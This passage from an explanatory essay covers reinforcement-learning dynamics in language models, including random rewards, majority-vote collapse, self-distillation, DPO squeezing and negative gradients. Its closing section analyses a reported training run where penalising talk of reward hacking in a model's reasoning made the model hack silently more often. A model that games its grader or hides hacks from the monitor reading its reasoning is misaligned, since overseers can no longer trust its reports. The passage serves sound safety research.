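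In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward training with the same model, data and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. They calculated that the raw training signal was about 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping was too weak for the model to learn anything from it.

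The runs are better evidence than the calculation. With random rewards, the raw signal keeps changing direction and largely cancels out over time, while a bias accumulates. A steady push one-seventeenth the size of the random ones would match their combined effect after about 17², or 290, updates, well within the 2,400 updates in 300 rounds of eight. The calculation doesn't show whether the correction from clipping is steady enough to do this, and the two groups' experiments gave conflicting results.

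Chen and colleagues agree more with Shao and colleagues about how clipping affects the variety of a model's outputs. They tracked the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many outputs and low when it nearly always writes the same thing. Entropy fell throughout training with clipping and rose without it. Clipping therefore concentrated the model on fewer outputs, as Shao and colleagues had proposed, but accuracy sometimes improved when entropy rose and sometimes failed to improve when it fell. When the same Qwen model was trained on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated with little gain.

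Random updates alone can explain part of the rise in entropy. Chen and colleagues show that, for a policy with two options, random updates lower entropy on average when the more likely option has a probability below about 82%, and raise it above that threshold. This is because a policy that is already nearly certain can't become much more certain, but it can become much less so. Language models are already nearly certain about many of their tokens.

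The paper's explanation for the improvement in accuracy is that wrongly assigned rewards harm stronger models less. In a group of 16 answers with 8 right, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the right answers by 4 on average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With 14 right, the reduction is 1.75. But in each case correct rewards would have given the right answers exactly that much advantage, so random rewards leave them with an average advantage of zero however strong the model is. The paper's account helps to explain why strong models have smoother training, but not why they improve.

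Chen and colleagues also found gains, with and without clipping, in a version of Llama that its developers had trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, and training broke down at around step 150. The effect therefore isn't confined to Qwen, but this result is not strong evidence against memorisation, since Chen and colleagues report that the models it was derived from were also contaminated with MATH-500.

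### The same coin tosses with different models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of memorisation, using newly generated arithmetic problems and copies of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training. Random rewards did little for copies from the first stage, which used mostly web text, but some copies from the next stage, which added more carefully chosen and task-focused text, improved a lot.

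In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two of these copies on the same answers with the same random rewards. The earlier copy came from the end of the first stage and the later one from just after it. They ran each combination 16 times.

| Who wrote the answers | Copy trained on them | Starting score | Average gain, in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
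| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Both copies learned from the same right answers that were rewarded by chance, so the number of those answers can't explain the difference between the copies. The later copy must already have had some ability that random updates could easily bring out.

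In the second row, one lucky run accounts for nearly all of the average gain. The 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, or 72 in total, and 66.5 of those came from the run that went from 13.5% to 80%. The other fifteen gained about a third of a point each on average. This looks like drift in a model where a few directions happen to be very useful, rather than a force that strengthens common behaviour every time.

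The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction presumably made the model produce something like mathematical reasoning, which random updates could then strengthen in some runs.

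*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, calls the cause of these gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. It reports agreement that a model's existing tendencies can determine the outcome, and that a test older than the model can make almost any reward look useful. The evidence supports a fairly modest claim about repetition, that when rewards are random and each batch is used for several updates, clipping can reduce a policy's variety and so favour what it already does. Whether a particular habit grows also depends on the model, the prompt and luck.

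### When the reward counts votes

Random rewards strengthen common behaviour only through side effects of the training method, but some other rewards favour it directly. For example, a developer who has no answer key can sample several answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct, and reward every answer that matches it.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the program samples three answers. A sample of A earns the reward unless both others are B, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so it earns the reward 84% of the time. A sample of B misses the reward only if both others are A, which happens 36% of the time, so it earns the reward 64% of the time. The program never checks which answer is correct, so these figures are the same even if B is right.

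| Probability of A | How often A earns the reward | How often B earns it | Average change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 84% | 64% | 0.048 |
| 0.80 | 96% | 36% | 0.096 |
| 0.95 | 99.8% | 9.8% | 0.043 |

The last column uses plain REINFORCE with two logits and a step size of 0.5, as in the example where every output earned the same reward and A's lead stayed the same on average. Here the difference between the two reward rates equals the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the second row. The more common answer earns more because it is more common, and this makes it even more common. This is the closest thing in reinforcement learning to Thorndike's law of exercise, but a developer has to build it into the reward.

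Rewards for confidence work in a similar way. If the reward for an answer is its own log-probability, the reward is −0.51 for A and −0.92 for B, so A again gets the higher reward because it is more likely. Other methods reward the model for low entropy or for certainty in its own answer. All of these methods can turn a 60% chance of giving an answer into near certainty, whether the answer is right or wrong, so they are useful when the model is right more often than wrong.

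In Shao's table, rewarding the most common answer gained almost as much as rewarding the right one. Shao and colleagues identified the most common answers once, before training, and kept them as fixed labels. If the program instead identifies them again for every batch, the labels change as the model changes, and an answer that becomes the most common by chance can stay that way because it is rewarded.

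### How every problem can end up with the same answer

When a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority vote of its own answers, long training can end with it giving the same answer to every question. Votes on separate questions should instead make the model surer of whatever it first believed about each one. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, describes a study by He and colleagues in which training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Ding offers an explanation for the odd finding that more data made things worse.

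In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and a weight of its own. All the problems also share one weight, which makes plus more or less likely on all of them. In a real network, the shared weight could correspond to a tendency to give a particular number or short answers. A problem's own weight changes only when that problem comes up, while the shared weight changes with every problem.

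Suppose a model answers plus with probability 0.6 on half the problems and minus with probability 0.6 on the other half. The pushes from the two halves on the shared weight cancel. Then suppose chance moves the shared weight a little, so that the probability of plus is 0.62 in the first half and 0.42 in the second. The average push towards plus from the first half is now 0.057, and the average push towards minus from the second half is 0.039. The shared weight therefore moves further towards plus, which widens the gap between the two pushes.

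This happens only while the model is still undecided on the problems. If the two halves start at 0.90 and 0.10, and a similar chance update moves them to 0.91 and 0.11, the pushes are 0.067 towards plus and 0.076 towards minus, so the shared weight moves back. With three samples per question, the change comes when the preferred answer has a probability of about 79%. The push grows as the model becomes surer up to that point, then shrinks because there is little left to learn.

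If the preferred answer to each problem passes 79% before the shared weight has moved far, the model keeps a separate answer for each problem. With twice as many problems, each one comes up half as often and takes twice as long to settle, while the shared weight moves as fast as before. In simulations where the preferred answer started at 62%, Ding found a threshold of about 536 problems. With fewer problems, the model became surer of its original answers, 80% of which were right. With more, it came to give the same answer to every problem and accuracy fell to chance, but the reward still rose to its maximum because every vote was unanimous.

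The threshold's closeness to the range in He's study means little, because Ding chose how strongly the problems were linked, and other choices gave thresholds from 60 to 8,740 problems. A larger batch raises the threshold only slightly. Averaging over more samples slows ordinary drift considerably, but here chance creates only the first small imbalance, which the votes then systematically increase.

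To see whether this happens in a real network, Ding trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to say whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Training on majority votes often made the networks collapse into giving the same answer to every input. This happened more often when there were more problems and when the starting model was less certain. Ding then built a version in which no change to the weights could push all answers the same way, and it never collapsed. When Ding put a shared weight back in, the collapses returned, and they happened almost every time once that weight was strong enough.

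This is good evidence for the cause, but the theory predicts outcomes less well. Predictions from the untrained networks were on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, and the networks collapsed more often than predicted. In one condition where the theory predicted no growth in the shared preference, 17 of 42 runs still collapsed. When the networks were also rewarded for using both answers equally often, they no longer gave every question the same answer, but their accuracy still fell to chance. They settled on another shared pattern that was unrelated to the sums.

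Ding's model, in its main form, has only two answers per question, and its problems are simpler than any a chatbot would face. But it shows that rewarding frequency on each question separately can spread one answer across all of them. The kettle phrase couldn't benefit from a vote on final numbers alone, but if the vote compared whole answers, a phrase that appeared in most of them could be reinforced on every question.

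### Copying oneself without a judge

A developer can also fine-tune the model on its own outputs without any reward. If the samples are fresh and unaltered, this changes nothing on average, but sampling at a low temperature favours likely outputs. Sampling at a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, which is why an output with a probability of 0.6 made up 69% of the samples in the earlier example.

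Each time the developer trains the model until it matches those samples, then samples again at the same temperature, the ratio between the two outputs is squared again. The common output goes from 60% in the original model to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This increase comes from applying the same small preference for likely outputs three times, with no reward and no reference to quality. A temperature above 1 does the opposite, and at T = 2 the common output falls from 60% to 55%.

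Truncation is another way to alter the samples. The sampler keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, perhaps the top ten. Suppose the right next token in a piece of code has a probability of 90%, and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over a hundred mistakes. Keeping the top ten raises the right token to 99%. Suppose instead that three tokens would each begin a reasonable solution, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, and the remaining 10% is again spread over a hundred mistakes. The three rise to 44%, 33% and 22%, so truncation removes rare mistakes but leaves the good solutions in the same proportions as before.

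Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested this on programming in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 problems, using altered temperature and truncation settings. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but didn't check whether any solution worked. They then fine-tuned the model on its own solutions.

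Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems, and from 18.3% to 33.6% on the hard ones. All six models tested improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 points. Changing the temperature of the original Qwen model without training it only moved its score between 41.3% and 43.5%, so a better temperature setting alone does not explain the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain using the two kinds of step in the truncation example. At some points in a program only one token works, and at others several are reasonable. A low temperature suppresses mistakes at the first kind of step but also removes useful variety at the second. Fine-tuning on truncated samples teaches the model to assign less probability to the mistakes, so the developer can then safely use a higher temperature. In the best run in one set, they sampled the training solutions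 at a temperature of 2, which makes the probabilities of the remaining tokens more equal. Self-training therefore doesn't have to make the most common output more common, because its effect depends on what the sampling settings remove.

They also report that the models' answers stayed varied after self-training. The share of problems Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved at least once in five attempts rose by 18.1 points, compared with 12.9 points for one attempt. The other Qwen models showed the same pattern. The evidence is much weaker for Llama, which gained 3.5 points with one attempt and 1.0 with five, and for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which gained 5.3 and 1.9.

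### What disappears over several generations

Zhang and colleagues copied each model once. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied chains of models in which each new model learns from text that the previous one wrote. They found that rare content disappears first, and called the process model collapse. Ding considers it related to the collapse under majority votes but distinct, because it happens across generations of models and needs no reward.

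Chance alone can remove an output for good when a developer refits a model to its own text, even without a low temperature. Suppose a model writes one kind of sentence 1% of the time and another 10% of the time, and a developer trains its successor on 100 of its sentences. The first kind has a 37% chance of being absent from those sentences, and the second has about a 0.003% chance. With 1,000 sentences, the chance of losing the first kind falls to about 0.004% per generation, although its frequency still drifts.

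Low-temperature sampling or truncation makes rare outputs disappear faster and more predictably, because it removes them systematically instead of by chance. Fresh text from outside the loop counteracts both kinds of loss. If half of each generation's training text came from the original source, where the rare sentence appears 1% of the time, the new training text would contain it about 0.5% of the time even if the previous model never wrote it.

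## What a penalty does to the penalised output and to the rest

Truncation keeps rare outputs out of the training text, whereas a penalty leaves unwanted outputs in and gives them a negative w, so that training makes them less likely. If every update on a behaviour strengthened it, penalising the kettle phrase would make the model produce it more often.

Suppose the chatbot introduces its answers with "so the kettle sings" 60% of the time, "therefore" 30% and "so the kettle whistles" 10%. Each phrase has its own logit, and the step size is 1. The program penalises "so the kettle whistles" once, with w = −1.

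| Phrase | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| So the kettle sings | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.71 |
| Therefore | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.26 |
| So the kettle whistles | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.03 |

The penalised phrase loses about three-quarters of its probability. Penalising a single output also lowers its probability in a real network if the step is small enough, because the update moves the weights in the direction that lowers that output's log-probability fastest. The penalty can fail if the step is too large or if the same batch rewards very similar outputs.

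In the other two rows, "So the kettle sings" becomes more likely and "therefore" less likely, although neither was rewarded or penalised. The penalty raises both logits, each by the phrase's own probability. But under softmax, a phrase becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change across all the phrases. That average is roughly 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.36, which is less than the 0.60 rise for "So the kettle sings" but more than the 0.30 rise for "therefore".

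Both kettle phrases belong to one habit, and their combined share has risen from 70% to 74%. A penalty can therefore weaken the penalised output while strengthening the habit it belongs to. The share rose because the program penalised only the rare kettle phrase. If it had penalised "so the kettle sings" instead, the three phrases would have ended at 44%, 44% and 12%, and the kettles' share would have fallen to 56%. A grader that penalises both kettle phrases will see the singing kettle six times as often as the whistling one, so on average its penalties reduce the habit.

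### Where the probability goes

Now suppose the developer keeps penalising the whistling kettle, whether or not the chatbot still writes it.

| Penalties so far | So the kettle sings | Therefore | So the kettle whistles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 98% | 2.4% | 0.002% |

The last four penalties lower the probability of the whistling kettle by less than three percentage points and that of "therefore" by about 24. A penalty has the same push of 1 − p as an imitation update, but with the opposite sign, so it gets stronger as p falls. By the fifth penalty, the phrase has almost no probability left to lose, but its logit still falls by nearly 1.

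Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They used it to explain why even preferred answers can become less likely under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Each DPO update gives the preferred answer a positive w and the rejected answer an equally large negative w, and both shrink in size as the gap between the two answers widens. The pairs often come from a fixed dataset, so the rejected answer may be one the model would hardly ever write, and every pass penalises it again. When developers run DPO this way for too long, both answers become less likely. Ren and Sutherland found that the lost probability went mostly to whatever output was already most likely. They suggest this is one reason models sometimes end up repeating the same simple phrases.

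Nothing about this is peculiar to language. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in multiclass logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is.

Penalising only fresh samples limits the damage. Once the whistling kettle is down to 2.6%, it turns up in about one answer in 38, and the program can penalise it only when it appears. GRPO's clipping can also limit how far penalties push a token down within a batch. On average, the leading answer still gains a slow advantage, as algebra did over trial and error, and this can add up. *SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in models trained with GRPO. When a few tokens already dominate, the probability taken from unlikely tokens goes mainly to the dominant ones, and the model's answers become less varied.

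### When the preferred answer loses too

In the three-phrase example, a preferred answer can't lose probability. If one update rewards "therefore" and penalises the whistling kettle with equal weight, "therefore" rises from 30% to 56%. A real network differs because its outputs share weights. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) analyses the consequences.

Before writing each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. Each token in its vocabulary also has a list, and the model multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products to get the token's logit. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of entries, but a simplified example can use one, which measures how affirmative a word is: +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". A developer wants the model to prefer "No" to "Never". Raising the number for the text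 so far by 1 shifts the model toward "No" over "Never", because it lowers the logit for "No" by 2 and the logit for "Never" by 3. It also raises the logit for "Yes" by 2.

If the prompt's number rises by 0.5, the logits for "Yes", "No" and "Never" change by +1, −1 and −1.5. A model that started with "No" at 85%, "Yes" at 10% and "Never" at 5% ends with "No" at 52%, "Yes" at 46% and "Never" at 2%. "No" is now 28 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the training is going well by DPO's measure.

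Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The figures below show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred and rejected words | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
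|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

In the first three rows, other spellings of the preferred word also gained probability. Razin and colleagues call any such fall in the preferred word's probability "likelihood displacement". It is harmless when the probability goes to words with the same meaning, as in the last row. Words with opposite meanings gained probability when the preferred and rejected words were similar.

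They then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and DPO trained it to favour refusals over replies that complied. But the models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, and training rewarded one and penalised the other. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on requests not used in training. Training only on pairs with two refusals also made the models refuse less.

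Most of the pairs contained no unsafe reply to penalise. The penalty fell on refusals and weakened other refusals along with its target. A developer who looked only at the refusal rate might mistakenly conclude that penalising unsafe replies had strengthened them.

Razin and colleagues could predict which pairs would make the preferred answer less probable from how similar the two answers were in the model's internal representation. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from ordinary preference datasets. The preferred answers lost more probability when the two answers in each pair were more similar, and gained probability in the least similar pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this. When they kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the least similar answers, the refusal rate no longer fell. Adding an imitation term for the preferred answer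 also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

Many developers have used DPO to make models more helpful, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement must often be harmless in that setting. It is dangerous mainly when the acceptable answers are very similar to each other and the unacceptable ones are the next most likely outputs.

### Right steps in wrong answers

GRPO trains on fresh samples, so the problem should be milder than in DPO. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They had a model write eight answers to each question and kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they made a single GRPO update and measured how much the probability of the right answers changed, resetting the weights before the next question. In a DeepSeek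 model with 1.5 billion weights, the right answers became less likely on a sizeable share of the questions. In two Qwen models, they became only slightly more likely on many questions. When the researchers set all the negative advantages to zero, the probability of the right answers usually rose much more.

The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One was how many primes below 30 are odd, which is nine. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but then listed the odd numbers only as far as 27, so it missed 29 and gave eight. GRPO penalised the correct list of primes as heavily as the mistake.

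In the group from the start, with three right answers and one wrong, a correct step that appears in all four answers gets 3 × 0.58 − 1.73, which is zero apart from rounding, so the wrong answer cancels the reinforcement that step got from the three right ones. In a real network, the penalty can also lower the probability of right answers that merely resemble the wrong one, as it did with the refusals.

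Deng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model with and without the penalties, and removing them altogether lowered its average score on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. The score was 41.9% when they removed or reduced the penalty only on those tokens of wrong answers that did most harm to the right ones. This selective approach beat ordinary GRPO in all five of their comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The smallest gain comes mostly from one extra problem solved on a 30-problem competition, so the evidence for the remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem.

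Other studies also find that penalising unlikely outputs does harm. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that take images as well as text, attributes the harm to "easy negatives", rejected answers that were already unlikely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studies models that learn to use a search tool, and derives that penalising wrong answers does the most harm when they are unlikely or closely resemble right ones. The result for unlikely answers fits Osband's complaint about rare actions.

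One proposed remedy, *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weakens the penalty only where the rejected answer has already become very unlikely. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), notes that many methods with quite different motivations do something similar. Some draw the rejected answers from the current model. Others strengthen the reward relative to the penalty, in one case by up to 50 times when the rejected answer is unlikely. A developer can do this crudely by changing rewards of 1 and 0 to 0.9 and −0.1, which makes each push on a right answer nine times as strong as each push on a wrong one. The thesis also notes that this whole line of work is limited, because a model can become more confident in right answers without becoming any better at finding them.

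### Penalties that are not penalties

A developer may intend a penalty and never deliver one, because what reaches the weights is w and not the grader's opinion.

A low score is a penalty only if it falls below the baseline. Plain REINFORCE has no baseline, so a bad answer that scores 0.1 has weight w = +0.1. With a baseline of 0.5, it would have w = 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Without the baseline, a policy that rarely samples better answers can keep strengthening a bad one for a long time, as happened in some of Chung's runs.

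GRPO can still reinforce an answer with a negative score if the other answers in its group score lower. Suppose four answers score −1, −1, −1 and −0.5. The average is −0.875, so the last answer has an advantage of +0.375. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.217 gives +1.73, the same advantage GRPO gives the only right answer in a group of four.

If all the answers fail equally, with scores of −1, each has an advantage of −1 − (−1) = 0. Training on a question therefore doesn't weaken a bad habit that makes the chatbot fail it every time, however harshly the grader marks the answers. It can weaken the habit only when some answer in the group scores higher than the others.

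When training reinforces a good answer, it also reinforces any bad step in it. In the group with three right answers, a false step in answer A gets an advantage of +0.58. If the grader notices the step and deducts 0.2, the four rewards are 0.8, 1, 1 and 0. The average is then 0.7 and A's advantage before scaling is 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1, so the deduction weakens the reinforcement but doesn't reverse it.

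Whether the false step spreads depends on how well answers without it score. If B and C reached the right answer without it, they now have larger advantages than A, and the step should become rarer over many updates. If the chatbot seldom succeeds without the step, answers containing it will score higher on average despite the deduction, and the step will become more common. Someone who knew only that the grader deducted points for the step and that it spread could easily blame the deductions.

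Fine-tuning offers one more way to miss, since the warnings around the Ed Sheeran documents never made w negative.

### Learning only from wrong answers

A model can learn a good deal from penalties that do reach its weights. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. One version of the model learned only from its right answers (w = 1), and another only from its wrong ones (w = −1). They measured how many test problems each version solved in one attempt, and how many it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

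| Trained on | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

The version that learned only from wrong answers never had an update that rewarded a right one, yet it came within a point of GRPO on a single attempt. It also kept the variety that helps a model solve a problem at least once in many tries. The version trained on right answers lost some of that variety and ended up below the untrained model at 256 attempts. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 3.3 points there is one problem.)

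The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B, which can either reason at length before answering or reply directly. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode. Penalties alone brought it to 94.0% on MATH in one attempt, almost matching the 94.5% it already scored in reasoning mode. Training on right answers alone did not improve the model.

These results should be discounted somewhat. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved under random rewards and could recite much of MATH-500 from memory, so a large gain on MATH is not hard to produce. Qwen3-4B already had the ability, and training only had to bring it out in a different mode. Both models come from one family, and all the tests are mathematics. Still, Deng's comparison also favours keeping the penalties, as does the older one in *DeepSeekMath*, where GRPO beat training on correct answers alone.

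Zhu and colleagues explain the result by how a penalty redistributes probability. Penalising a wrong token raises the logits of the alternatives according to how probable they already were, so if the model already favours good answers, probability shifts towards them. Thorndike's subjects had little information to guide their next choice after hearing "wrong", whereas a trained language model usually already assigns substantial probability to another answer.

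The same arithmetic produces squeezing, and the two findings are compatible. Penalising the phrase at 60% helped both of the others, while penalising the one at 10% helped only the leader. A model that writes its own answers makes its common mistakes far more often than its rare ones, so most of its penalties spread probability across the other outputs. Rejected answers in a fixed dataset, however, may be unlikely under the model from the outset. Zhu and colleagues call the redistribution proportional, which is a little misleading. In the three-phrase example, the singing kettle started twice as likely as "therefore", and one penalty on the whistling kettle raised that ratio to 2.7.

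On average, the two halves of the training should have the same effect. Rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong differ only by a constant from rewards of 0 for right and −1 for wrong, and that constant does not change the average update. The difference in their results must therefore come from something other than the average update.

One likely source of the difference is the questions that the model always gets right. Training on wrong answers never updates the model on those questions, while training on right answers keeps reinforcing the sampled answers with w = 1, so the model can drift towards whichever right answers it happened to sample. Zhu and colleagues also made several updates from each batch, which strengthens this drift. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the model's entropy fell fast when it trained on right answers alone but stayed close to the original when it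 trained on wrong answers. A run with one update per batch and very many samples per question would test the explanation, because the two kinds of training should then behave almost alike.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a model with both the reward for right answers and the penalty for wrong ones, but cut the reward to a tenth of its size. This matched the best single-attempt score on MATH, 76.6%, and solved 96.7% of the problems within 256 attempts, so the model reached this accuracy without losing much variety.

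The choice of wrong answers also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, because these teach the main model more than obvious blunders do. It cites Hamdan and Yuret, who found that near misses were much more instructive than random errors. This is probably compatible with the finding that wrong answers do the most damage when they resemble right ones. A near miss isolates the step that went wrong, so penalising it helps if the penalty falls on that step and does harm if it falls on all the correct steps around it.

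### A penalty on talking about shortcuts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty meant for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google published the report in October 2026 alongside a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

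| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning fell under the penalty, but the hacking itself continued and seems to have become more common. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly level, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

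The 61% fall in hacking words overstates how far the model stopped admitting its hacks. Suppose it hacked 100 times at the start, 11 of them silently. If hacking rose by 26%, it hacked 126 times at the end, about 46 of them silently and 80 openly. On that rough estimate, silent hacks quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. Much of the fall in hacking words must then have come from the model saying less about each hack, or from less talk of hacking where it didn't hack.

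Any penalty that depends on the model admitting a hack will favour silent hacks as long as the hack itself is still rewarded. In an invented example, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, a silent hack earns 1, and a hack that the model mentions earns 0.4 after the penalty. If 55% of answers are honest, 40% are open hacks and 5% are silent hacks, the average reward is 0.43. Honest attempts and open hacks then both have an advantage of −0.03, while silent hacks have an advantage of +0.57, so training favours hacking without mentioning it.

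The run can't show how much the penalty contributed to the rise in hacking. Ordinary training on a flawed grader rewards hacks even without a penalty, and the quoted passage gives no hacking rate for the comparison run. Google analysed the run after the fact, and because it was a single small run, drift could explain some of the change. To separate the penalty's effect from that of ordinary training, a developer would have to train several copies with the penalty on the reasoning, several with the same penalty on the hacked code, and several with neither, then count the hacks in the code itself.
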